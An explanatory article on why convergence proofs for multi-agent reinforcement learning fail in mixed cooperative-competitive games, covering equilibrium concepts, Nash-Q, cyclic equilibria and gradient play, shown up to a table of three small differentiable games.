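# Mixed cooperative-competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning: why convergence is hard to prove and why the setting is studied less

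## What is a mixed cooperative-competitive setting, and what counts as convergence?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers usually classify its problems by how the agents' interests relate. In a cooperative problem all the agents want the same thing, in a competitive one they want opposite things, and in a mixed one their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Road traffic, markets and team sports are all mixed. So are some of the field's best-known demonstrations, such as OpenAI Five, a team of five learned players that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Researchers can prove that certain learning rules converge in cooperative problems and in competitive problems with two players. They have far fewer such proofs for mixed problems, where even defining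 convergence takes some care.

### From one learner to many

Reinforcement learning with a single agent is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) is this expected sum when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected sum when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π.

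Q-learning, the classic algorithm, keeps a running estimate of the Q-values of the best policy and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The estimates converge to the true values with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions and α follows a suitable schedule, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019). Instead of a table of values, policy gradient methods use a policy with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, and change them in the direction that raises the expected return. The standard guarantees for both methods assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed while the agent learns.

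A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, extends the model to n agents. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states S that all of them observe, an action set Aᵢ for each agent i, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), a reward function Rᵢ for each agent, and a discount factor γ. At every step the agents see the state and act simultaneously, the state changes according to all their actions together, and each agent collects its own reward. Agent i's value is

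Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ],

where aₜ is the joint action at time t and the expectation depends on everybody's policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out how little has changed on paper: a combination of action sets replaces the single action set, and a list of rewards replaces the single reward. The consequences are large. If the other agents hold their policies fixed, agent i still faces an ordinary Markov decision process and the single-agent guarantees apply. If the others are learning too, the transition probabilities and rewards that agent i experiences drift as it learns, and the guarantees lapse.

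### Three reward structures

In a fully cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. In a fully competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, and most of the theory concerns two agents, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game has no restriction on how the rewards relate, so the class includes both of these as special cases. Their special structure makes proofs possible, because cooperative agents all maximize the same quantity, and in a two-agent competitive game one agent maximizes a value that the other minimizes. The mixed setting consists of the general-sum games that are neither fully cooperative nor fully competitive.

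The word "mixed" covers two different settings. Zhang and colleagues use it for self-interested agents in general and also for competing teams. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses it only for two teams whose members share a reward and whose team rewards sum to zero. A theorem about one setting may not apply to the other, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

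A shared fishery illustrates the self-interested kind. The state is the stock of fish. Each season, every crew decides how much to catch, the remaining fish breed, and each crew's reward is its own catch. All the crews benefit from a healthy stock, but every fish one crew catches is unavailable to the others, so any two crews' interests partly overlap.

An example of the team kind is several slow pursuers hunting one faster prey. No pursuer can run the prey down alone, so they have to cut off its escape together. They share a reward whenever any of them makes a catch, and the prey loses what they gain. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) calls a game between a team with identical interests and a single opponent an adversarial team Markov game. With several agents on both sides, it becomes a general team zero-sum game, like football. In these games,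 any two agents are either fully aligned or fully opposed, so the setting is mixed only when all the agents are considered together.

### What counts as a solution

With a single agent, the goal is clearly to find the policy with the highest value. With several agents, the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others, so game theorists look for joint policies that are stable in some sense. Stability can be defined in several ways, and a small example shows how they differ.

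In one season of the fishery, two boats can each fish lightly or heavily. If both fish heavily, the stock collapses. Each cell gives boat 1's reward, then boat 2's.

| | Boat 2 fishes lightly | Boat 2 fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat 1 fishes lightly** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Boat 1 fishes heavily** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The numbers come from Chicken, a standard game that the field's main textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), uses for the same purpose.

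A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In a Markov game, this means that no agent i can increase its value Vᵢ(s) in any state s by making such a change. The fishery table has three equilibria. In two of them, one boat fishes heavily and the other lightly, earning 7 and 2. In the third, each boat fishes heavily with probability 1/3 and earns 14/3, about 4.67. If both boats fished lightly, each would earn 6, but this is not an equilibrium because either boat could earn 7 by switching to heavy fishing.

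In an approximate or ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its behaviour alone. Algorithms need this slack because, with more than two agents, an exact equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot store exactly. However, an ε-Nash equilibrium can give rewards that no exact equilibrium produces. With ε = 1, for example, both boats fishing lightly qualifies, and each boat gets 6. The rewards can also be much lower than in an exact equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues give a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player 100, while a 1-Nash equilibrium gives each of them 1. A small ε therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents' behaviour or rewards are close to those of an exact equilibrium.

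To measure how far a joint policy is from equilibrium, researchers add up what each agent could gain by switching to its best response. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) calls this sum the Nash gap, or NashConv, and a closely related measure is called exploitability. The Nash gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. When two boats both fish lightly, each could gain 1 by switching, so the gap is 2. Computing the gap in a Markov game requires solving one single-agent problem per agent, with the other agents' policies held fixed.

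Teams need a stricter notion than Nash equilibrium. Suppose two pursuers catch the prey 10% of the time if both chase it from behind, 50% of the time if each blocks one end of the canyon, and never if only one blocks, because the other end is open. Both chasing is then a Nash equilibrium, since neither pursuer gains by switching alone, even though the team would do better if both switched. A team Nash equilibrium rules this out by requiring that no team can gain even if all its members switch together. Xu and colleagues call the two notions local and global Nash equilibrium. Every global equilibrium is also a local one, but they built a game between two equal teams to show that the reverse is false. Every player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 1, the teams tie. A player who switches to 0 alone loses the team a point, but a team that switches to 0 together wins. All ones is therefore a local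 equilibrium but not a global one, and the only global equilibrium is for both teams to play all zeros. The matching measure, team exploitability, is how much a whole team could win by best responding jointly.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem guarantees that it makes no difference which side announces its policy first. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that team games have no such theorem. If teammates randomise independently, a team may do better or worse depending on which team commits first. A team Nash equilibrium in independent policies would make the two orders equal, so none can exist in a game where the order matters. An equilibrium does exist if teammates can share a random signal that the opponents do not see, since each team then behaves like one player. Papers on team games therefore need to specify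 whether teammates randomise independently or share a signal.

Shared randomness also allows weaker kinds of equilibrium for self-interested agents. Suppose a harbour master draws a cell of the fishery table at random and tells each boat its own part. The draw has both boats fishing lightly with probability 1/2, and each of the two lopsided outcomes has probability 1/4. If both boats follow their instructions, each earns 5.25 on average. If one instead commits in advance to fishing heavily, it also earns 5.25 (7 × 3/4), and if it commits to fishing lightly, it earns 5. Since neither commitment does better, the draw is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its total reward of 10.5 is higher than that of all three Nash equilibria, whose totals are 9, 9 and 9.33. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the weaker definition can only add acceptable outcomes.

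Coarse correlated equilibrium can allow a considerably larger set of outcomes than the stricter correlated equilibrium, under which an agent must have no reason to disobey even after hearing its own recommendation. The two are equivalent when two agents have two actions each, but can differ with three. Garrido-Merchán's example is rock-paper-scissors with a signal that always recommends the same move to both players, choosing each move with probability 1/3. Both players average zero, and no fixed move does better against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, so the coarse condition holds. But a player told "rock" knows that the opponent will also play rock, and would rather play paper.

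No-regret learning connects these static notions to learning. After T rounds, an agent's regret is the reward it would have earned by always playing the best single action, against the actions the others actually took, minus the reward it did earn. The agent has no regret if its regret divided by T tends to zero or below as T grows. Albrecht and colleagues give an example of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent scores −21 where constant defection would have scored −15, so its regret is 6, or 0.6 per round. When every agent has no regret, none could have done better on average with a fixed action, which is the coarse correlated condition applied to the record of play. The record therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. However, regret takes the others' actions as given, and agents that adapt might have responded differently if the agent had acted differently.

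### What "converges" can mean

A learning algorithm produces a sequence of joint policies. Convergence theorems are claims about that sequence, and they vary widely in strength.

The weakest form of convergence is that the policies stop changing. This is not very useful on its own, because any learner will stop changing, however poor its policy, if its learning rate shrinks fast enough. By default, Albrecht and colleagues use a stronger definition, in which the current joint policy tends to a solution such as a Nash equilibrium. This is last-iterate convergence, and it is usually what practitioners who deploy the final policy have in mind.

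A game can have several equilibria, so proving that agents reach one does not show which one they reach. In the fishery, a boat may end up with 7, 4.67 or 2, and all three count as success. Agents can reach a poor equilibrium even when their interests are fully aligned. Garrido-Merchán describes a cooperative game with three equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4 to both players. An agent whose partner is still exploring at random sees average rewards of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 for the corresponding actions, because a failed attempt at either of the better equilibria can give a reward of −20. The agent therefore picks the third action, and two such learners settle on the equilibrium worth 4. A proof of convergence to a good equilibrium has to rule out this outcome, and few researchers attempt such a proof.

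Many theorems concern the average of the policies over training instead. Fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best responds to how often the opponent has played each move, shows the difference. Garrido-Merchán ran it for 20,000 steps in matching pennies, a two-player zero-sum game. The players' average frequency of heads reached 0.5025, close to the equilibrium value of 0.5, but at every step the current policy was a single predictable move that an opponent could fully exploit. Average-iterate convergence is useful if one can store or imitate the average policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the latest checkpoint is good.

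Averages are also harder to use outside two-player zero-sum games. In other games, the no-regret guarantee applies to the average of joint play, including any correlation the agents developed while learning. Averaging each agent's policy separately and then playing the averaged policies together discards that correlation, and the result need not be an equilibrium of any kind. The average of joint play also need not settle on a point, since it can approach the set of equilibria and keep moving within it.

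Finally, not every convergence theorem states a rate. A theorem that guarantees convergence only in the limit doesn't rule out an impractically long wait. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret rule, has total regret over T rounds that grows at most in proportion to √T, so its average regret is bounded by a constant times 1/√T. Cutting this bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds, which is slow but predictable enough to plan for.

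A flat learning curve does not establish any of these claims. In a simulation of rock-paper-scissors, Garrido-Merchán found that the policies circled the equilibrium indefinitely. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so a plot of rewards would have stayed at zero. Measuring exploitability would have revealed the motion, so exploitability is better evidence when it is feasible to compute.

It also matters whether the sequence is supposed to converge to a stationary or a nonstationary policy. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a nonstationary, or time-dependent, policy may also depend on how many steps have passed. In games with a fixed last step, even a single agent sometimes needs a nonstationary policy, because the best action in a given state can change as the end approaches. In infinite discounted games, a stationary Nash equilibrium always exists, as *Zero-sum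 Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) notes, but it can be hard to find. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are intractable to compute in general, while agents can learn nonstationary ones efficiently.

Policies that depend on the whole history add still more equilibria. Suppose the two boats meet every season with the same reward table, and each fishes lightly until the other fishes heavily, then fishes heavily for good. A boat that breaks this pattern gains 1 once, then earns at most 2 a season instead of 6. If the discount factor is at least 0.2, it gains nothing overall by doing this, so fishing lightly becomes an equilibrium outcome, though it was not one in a single season. Folk theorems show more generally that with patient enough agents, almost any reasonable division of rewards is an equilibrium outcome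 of the repeated game. A reader who knows only that the agents converged to an equilibrium therefore knows very little about what they ended up doing.

Some researchers doubt that equilibrium is the right goal. Zhang and colleagues report the objection that Nash equilibrium assumes agents can reason about one another without limit, and the suggestion that designers might do better to seek the learner that performs best against a given class of opponents. Garrido-Merchán objects that equilibrium is often not what a designer wants. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only equilibrium gives the two players a total reward of 2, while cooperation would give them 6.

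## Why do convergence proofs for shared or opposed interests fail when interests are mixed?

Even if a designer accepts Nash equilibrium as the goal despite these doubts, the agents still have to reach it. The classic convergence proofs for one agent, for agents with a shared reward and for two opposed agents all show that each round of updates shrinks the error in the value estimates by a fixed factor. When interests are mixed, the error can grow instead, even in games with only two agents and two actions.

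### One agent in a fixed environment

On average, Q-learning replaces its table of estimates Q with a new table TQ, where

(TQ)(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The sum is over next states s′, and T is the Bellman operator. If two tables differ by at most ε in every entry, their maxima in any state also differ by at most ε, because a maximum cannot change by more than the numbers it comes from. The operator multiplies this difference by γ, so the tables it produces differ by at most γε.

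A contraction is an operator that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that applying a contraction repeatedly leads to the same fixed point from any start, and here that point is the table of true Q-values. If the factor γ is 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 1 after 22 applications.

Q-learning has no access to P, so it applies a noisy version of T to one entry at a time, and the shrinking learning rate averages out the noise. The proof therefore depends on T being a contraction and staying the same throughout learning.

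### Shared rewards and opposed rewards

If all agents have the same reward, a designer can treat them as one learner that chooses a joint action. The learner then maximizes over joint actions, and the single-agent convergence proof applies unchanged. The table is larger, however, because three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions in every state.

Agents that cannot see each other's actions cannot fill in such a table, but the shared reward still helps them, because any change that raises one agent's return raises everyone's. If the agents take turns improving deterministic policies, each change raises the common return, so they never revisit an earlier joint policy. Since there are finitely many such policies, the agents must eventually reach one that no agent can improve alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the common return as a potential function, an idea that extends to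 Markov potential games, where agents' rewards can differ.

Learners with a shared reward may still converge to a suboptimal equilibrium. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier) studied how the game and the exploration strategy affect whether Q-learners with a shared reward reach an optimal equilibrium or a suboptimal one. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) later gave a guarantee that independent learners with a common interest reach the team optimum.

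For two opposed agents, Shapley found the right replacement for the maximum in 1953. Treat each state as a one-shot game, called a stage game, whose payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the discounted values of the next states. The value of a zero-sum stage game with payoff matrix M is

val(M) = max over x of min over y of xᵀMy,

where x and y are the two players' probabilities over actions. If every entry of M changes by at most ε, a policy that guaranteed the first player v before the change still guarantees at least v − ε. The same reasoning applies to the opponent, so the value moves by at most ε. Multiplying by γ again gives a contraction. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that Shapley's method is nearly identical to single-agent value iteration (repeated application of T with a known model), with this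 value in place of the maximum.

Players in a zero-sum game also don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. In *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013) note that all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum matrix game give the same payoffs, and that if the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium. Each player can therefore compute its own strategy independently.

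*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) turned Shapley's method into a learning algorithm, minimax-Q. In each state, the agent keeps a Q-value for every combination of its own action and its opponent's, and it updates these values using the minimax value of the next state. The estimates converge if the agents keep trying every pair of actions in every state, even if the opponent's policy never settles.

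Littman tested minimax-Q on a small soccer game with one player per side, and Albrecht and colleagues report the results. After a million training steps, each learned policy played an opponent trained to beat it. The minimax-Q policy won 37.5% of episodes, short of the 50% expected of a fully converged policy. A policy from ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the opponent during training, won none because it was deterministic and therefore predictable. Against a hand-built opponent with weaknesses, ordinary Q-learning did better than minimax-Q, winning 76.3% of episodes compared with 53.7%.

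### The environment moves when other agents learn

Under independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm such as Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment. The transition probabilities that agent i experiences are then

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where the sum is over the other agents' actions and the product is over the other agents j. Since Pᵢ contains the others' policies πⱼ, it drifts as they learn. This drift is non-stationarity. The Bellman operator at any moment is still a contraction, but it pulls the estimates toward a different table from the one it pulled them toward earlier. Agent i's own learning also helps to move that target, since the others respond to what it does.

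The fishery table shows how learning can fail to converge. If boat 2 fishes lightly with probability p, boat 1 earns 7p on average from heavy fishing and 2 + 4p from light fishing, so heavy fishing pays better when p is above 2/3. Suppose both boats fish lightly 90% of the time. Each learns that heavy fishing earns 6.3 against 5.6 for light fishing, and both switch. Now heavy fishing earns close to nothing and light fishing about 2, so both switch back. Boats that learn at the same speed can keep switching together without settling.

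Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of an idealised form of independent Q-learning, with extremely small steps, in games with two agents and two actions. Learning always converges to a Nash equilibrium in some classes of game and never does in others. In the classes that contain Chicken (the game in the fishery table) and the prisoner's dilemma, it converges only under certain conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, learning can also be chaotic, and the agents then earn more on average than they would in equilibrium.

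Independent learners face non-stationarity in cooperative and zero-sum games as well as mixed ones, but in cooperative and zero-sum games researchers can use the structure of the rewards to control it. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) gives a convergent rule for two opposed agents that have very little information about the game. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) covers agents that observe only their own payoffs. Each agent keeps a fast estimate of local rewards and transitions and a slow estimate of long-term values. The guarantee applies to zero-sum and identical-interest games.

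Another response is to remove the non-stationarity by letting every agent observe all actions and rewards. The agents can then learn the value of each joint action, which does not depend on the other agents' current behavior. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) objects that most such methods require coordination and heavy computation, and so resemble ways to compute an equilibrium more than ways self-interested agents would learn. Even if a designer accepts this, the second half of the proof must still show that when the estimates change, the next-state value used in the update changes by no more than they do.

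### Small changes in payoff, large changes in value

In a game with mixed interests, a state may have several equilibria with different payoffs. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) point out that an update based on "the" Nash payoff is therefore not well defined until someone adds a rule for choosing among them. Such a rule can itself stop the update from being a contraction, as in this stage game, where d is close to zero:

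| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 + d |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. A third equilibrium, in which the players randomise, gives each only about 2/3. A natural rule is to choose the equilibrium with the highest total reward. The totals are 3 for A and 3 + d for B, so the rule selects A when d is negative and B when d is positive. Moving d from −0.01 to 0.01 changes one payoff by only 0.02, but player 1's value drops from 2 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.02 between two tables of estimates becomes a difference of 0.9 after one update. The total reward barely changes, but each player updates its estimates from its own share, which changes by about 1. Noise in the estimates can keep flipping the sign of d, and each flip passes a large error back to earlier states.

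A different rule would avoid the problem in this game. If the players can share a random signal, they could use it to pick A about half the time and B the rest, earning about 1.5 each, and this value changes smoothly with d. But some games with a single equilibrium have the same problem. Suppose two boats share a harbour, and each can carry its waste out to sea or dump it in the harbour. Each boat earns 2 if the other carries its waste out, and dumping adds d to the dumper's reward.

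If d is 0.01, each boat does better by dumping, whatever the other does, so both dump and each earns 0.01. If d is −0.01, perhaps because of a small fine, both carry and each earns 2. The payoffs in the two games differ by at most 0.02, but the equilibrium values differ by 1.99. Each game has only one equilibrium, even among coarse correlated equilibria, so no rule for choosing among equilibria can remove the jump.

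This cannot happen when interests are fully shared or fully opposed, the two classes with proofs. If the boats shared one reward, dumping would cost the dumper 2 as well, and if they were opposed, it would earn the dumper 2, so a change of 0.02 would not reverse the decision in either case. With mixed interests, an agent that is almost indifferent between two actions can control a large part of another agent's payoff.

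### Nash-Q, friend-or-foe Q and correlated Q

Nash-Q is the most direct extension of minimax-Q to general-sum games. Each agent keeps a Q-table over joint actions for every agent, treats the tables at the next state as a stage game, finds a Nash equilibrium of it, and uses its own payoff there in the update. Hu and Wellman proposed the method in 1998 with a convergence proof. The proof allowed each stage game to meet either of two conditions:

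- **Global optimum:** some joint policy gives every agent the highest payoff it can get anywhere in the stage game.
- **Saddle point:** some Nash equilibrium has the property that if one agent departs from it, the others do better.

Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the proof did not cover the case in which the true stage game has a saddle point and the estimated one has a global optimum. In Bowling's counterexample, every estimate is within ε of its true value, but the estimated equilibrium gives each player 1 + ε and the true one gives 1 − ε. The error passed back to the preceding state is therefore 2γε, which is larger than ε whenever γ is above 1/2. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 grows to 0.18. As in the harbour game, a small incentive changes sign. The harbour game meets the 1998 conditions on both sides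 of that change, so those conditions allow jumps of any size.

Bowling's fix is to require that either every stage game has a global optimum or every stage game has a saddle point. The earlier proofs' arguments then apply. At a global optimum, an agent's value is the largest entry in its own table, as with a shared reward. At a saddle point, its value is the minimax value of its own table, as in a zero-sum game, because its equilibrium policy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff (the other agent's departures can only help it) and the other agent's policy prevents it from getting more. Nash-Q therefore converges when the stage games all behave like shared-reward games or all behave like zero-sum games, the two cases theorists could already handle.

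The fishery table meets neither condition. Each boat does best when it alone fishes heavily, so there is no global optimum. In each of the three equilibria, at least one boat does worse if the other deviates by fishing heavily, so none is a saddle point.

The condition applies to every table of estimates during learning, so a game that meets it at its true values may still violate it before learning ends. Bowling notes that one table may meet the condition and the next fail it, and that every table must match the type of the true table, which the agents do not know. Bowling and Veloso conclude that nobody can predict whether the condition will hold throughout a run.

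The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested the algorithm on two grid games whose stage games violated the condition. Learning always converged in the game with one equilibrium Q-function and sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. In both games, the agents were more likely to find a jointly optimal path than agents using single-agent Q-learning. Two small games are too few to show how often the condition can safely be ignored.

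*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduced a method that avoids computing equilibria. In the two-player version, the designer labels the other agent a friend or a foe. An agent facing a friend values a state at the largest entry in its own table, and an agent facing a foe uses the minimax value. Both operators are contractions, so the estimates always converge. They converge to the values of a Nash equilibrium if the whole game has an equilibrium that is a global optimum (for friends) or a saddle point (for foes). Otherwise the estimates can be badly wrong. In the fishery, two boats that treat each other as friends each expect 7, fish heavily, and get 0. Two that treat each other as foes each expect 2, fish lightly, and get 6, which is not an equilibrium outcome.

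Correlated Q-learning finds a correlated equilibrium of the stage game instead of a Nash equilibrium, and linear programming can do this efficiently. There are usually more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria, so the rule for choosing among them matters more. The rule can maximise the sum of the agents' rewards, the smallest reward, the largest reward, or the reward of one chosen agent. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, found that the algorithm learned equilibrium policies on a standard set of test games, and proved that certain variants converge in zero-sum and common-interest games. Albrecht and colleagues know of no formal conditions that guarantee convergence in general. The harbour game shows why a better selection rule cannot provide such conditions.

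### When Q-values do not determine the equilibrium

A game with a fixed last step can be solved without a contraction. Kearns and colleagues start at the end, pick any Nash equilibrium of the final stage game, use its payoffs to build the stage games one step earlier, and work backward. Since the payoffs of later play are already exact, the resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, whatever rule is used to pick the equilibria. The running time grows with the square of the number of states and exponentially with the number of players. When they applied the same recursion to infinite-horizon discounted games, they found a general-sum game in which it never converges.

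Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed a more basic problem than unstable updates. Their games have two players, two states and deterministic transitions. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1 and only player 2 in state 2, so the players never choose simultaneously. The player choosing can "keep" the turn or "send" play to the other state. The table gives their example, with discount factor 3/4, beside an altered version. Each pair lists player 1's number first.

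| Move | Next state | Rewards, original | Rewards, altered | Equilibrium Q-values, both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 2 | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 2 | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

The original game has no equilibrium in deterministic stationary policies. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send, because returning play to state 1 earns it another 3. If player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep. If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because it then collects 3 at every step. Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games, for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium", and prove that each has exactly one stationary equilibrium. In the original game's stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3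 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

At that equilibrium, player 1's Q-values for keeping and sending are both 4, and so are player 2's. Even exact Q-values therefore show only that each player is indifferent between the two actions. They don't determine the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12, which depend on what makes the other player indifferent. The altered game has the same Q-values, but in its only stationary equilibrium both players send with probability 1/2. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has such a counterpart, so no method that derives a stationary policy from Q-values alone can be right in all of these games, however accurate its estimates. They note that storing state values as well might solve the problem, since those differ between the two games. Methods that store the policy itself, such as gradient ascent on each agent's reward, also avoid this problem but have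 other difficulties.

Value iteration on the original game produces a cycle instead. Starting from zero, it soon repeats five pairs of choices: both players keep, both keep again, only player 1 sends, both send, and only player 2 sends. Each pair is a best response to the values from the previous round. If the players follow the pairs in reverse order, using a shared clock to track which is next, the five pairs form an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by departing at any point in the cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. In this example, when play starts in a player's own state, that player gets more than the 4 that the stationary equilibrium gives. Player 1 gets between about 5.2 and 6.8, depending on the clock, and player 2 gets between about 4.3 and 4.7.

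Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with the highest-total rule finds a cyclic equilibrium in every NoSDE game. They also tested it on random games with discount factor 3/4. In turn-taking games with two to five states, it settled into a cycle of at most 100 policies 99.99% of the time. Among the games where it failed to reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic one, and in the other 52% one existed but value iteration missed it. In games where both players chose at once, with ten states and three actions each, the highest-total rule found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of games, but in 26% of games none of the variants they tried reached a stationary equilibrium.

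These results make the cyclic equilibrium a reasonable target for planning, but they do not settle the convergence question. For general games, Zinkevich and colleagues leave open how long the search takes and how long the cycles can be. The players also need a shared clock, which independent learners do not automatically have. However, Deng, Li and colleagues prove in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* that finding approximate stationary equilibria is PPAD-complete, so there is probably no fast algorithm that finds them in every game.

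*Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) describes a three-player game in which all equilibria are cyclic. The players maximize their long-run average reward, so the theorem that every discounted game has a stationary equilibrium does not apply.

*Solving Stochastic Games* (Mac Dermed and Isbell, 2009) avoids choosing one equilibrium too early. For each state, its algorithm keeps the whole set of payoff combinations that the players could achieve, and passes that set, rather than a single value, back to earlier states. The sets can have complicated shapes, so the algorithm approximates them with hyperplanes and accepts a small error.

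## What happens when each agent follows the gradient of its own reward?

Agents that follow policy gradients represent their policies directly, so they don't have to turn Q-values into probabilities. Under mild conditions, a single agent learning this way converges to a point where the gradient is zero. When several agents learn this way at once, they can cycle forever, move away from a Nash equilibrium, or converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. All three outcomes can occur with only two agents that have one parameter each.

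### Learning near a fixed point

Papers on this subject usually give each agent a loss to minimise, which is its reward with the sign reversed. Suppose agent 1 controls a number x and has loss ℓ₁(x, y), and agent 2 controls y and has loss ℓ₂(x, y). In simultaneous gradient play with step size h, they update together:

x ← x − h ∂ℓ₁/∂x

y ← y − h ∂ℓ₂/∂y

Each agent differentiates only its own loss, and only with respect to its own parameter. Learning stops when both derivatives are zero, which is called a fixed point. If the losses are smooth and the parameters can take any value, every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point, since an agent with a nonzero derivative could lower its loss by changing its parameter slightly.

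Close to a fixed point, the second derivatives determine what happens. They form a matrix J:

| | Effect of a change in x | Effect of a change in y |
|---|---|---|
| **On agent 1's gradient** | ∂²ℓ₁/∂x² | ∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y |
| **On agent 2's gradient** | ∂²ℓ₂/∂x∂y | ∂²ℓ₂/∂y² |

The diagonal entries measure how each agent's loss curves in its own parameter, and the other two measure how one agent's move changes the other's gradient. One step of gradient play multiplies a small displacement from the fixed point by I − hJ, where I is the identity matrix. If J has an eigenvalue a + bi, each step multiplies the size of the matching part of the displacement by √((1 − ha)² + h²b²). When a is positive, this factor is below 1 for every step size h between 0 and 2a/(a² + b²). *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition in its convergence proofs. So if every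 eigenvalue has a positive real part, gradient play with small enough steps converges from nearby starts. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, gradient play moves away from the fixed point from almost every nearby start, however small the steps.

With a single loss, J is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and gradient descent does not rotate. With two losses, J may not be symmetric. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits J into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the agents jointly descend a single function even though each looks only at its own loss. If S is zero everywhere, the paper calls the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. The agents then move at right angles to the direction that would shrink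 their gradients, so with infinitesimal steps the combined size of the gradients stays constant and the agents typically orbit.

Potential games are easy to solve by ordinary gradient play, and Hamiltonian games by descending the squared norm of the gradients. Most games have both potential and Hamiltonian components. Opposed interests do not guarantee rotation. For example, the zero-sum game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²) is a potential game, with potential x² − y².

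### Three small games

In each of these games, the origin (x = y = 0) is the only fixed point.

| Game | Loss of agent 1 | Loss of agent 2 | Rows of J | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling game | xy | −xy | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | ±i |
| Saddle game | x²/2 + 2xy | y²/2 + 2xy | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 3 and −1 |
| Trap game | −x²/4 + 2xy | y²/2 − 2xy | (−1/2, 2) and (−2, 1) | about 0.25 ± 1.85i |

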